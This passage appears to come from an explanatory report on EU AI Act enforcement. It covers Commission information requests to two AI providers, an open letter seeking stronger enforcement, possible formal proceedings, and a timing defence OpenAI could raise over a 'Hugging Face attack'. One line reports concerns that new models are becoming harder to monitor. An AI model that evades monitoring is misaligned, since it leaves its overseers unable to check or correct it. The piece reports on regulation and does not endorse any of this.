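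By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wanted it to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, they called for "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines", in Uuk's summary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves.

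Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

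If the Commission opens proceedings over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI will have an argument about timing as well as the one about research and testing. The attack took place a few weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed, so OpenAI could argue that it can't be fined for anything that had ended by that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate risk assessment or security continued afterwards.
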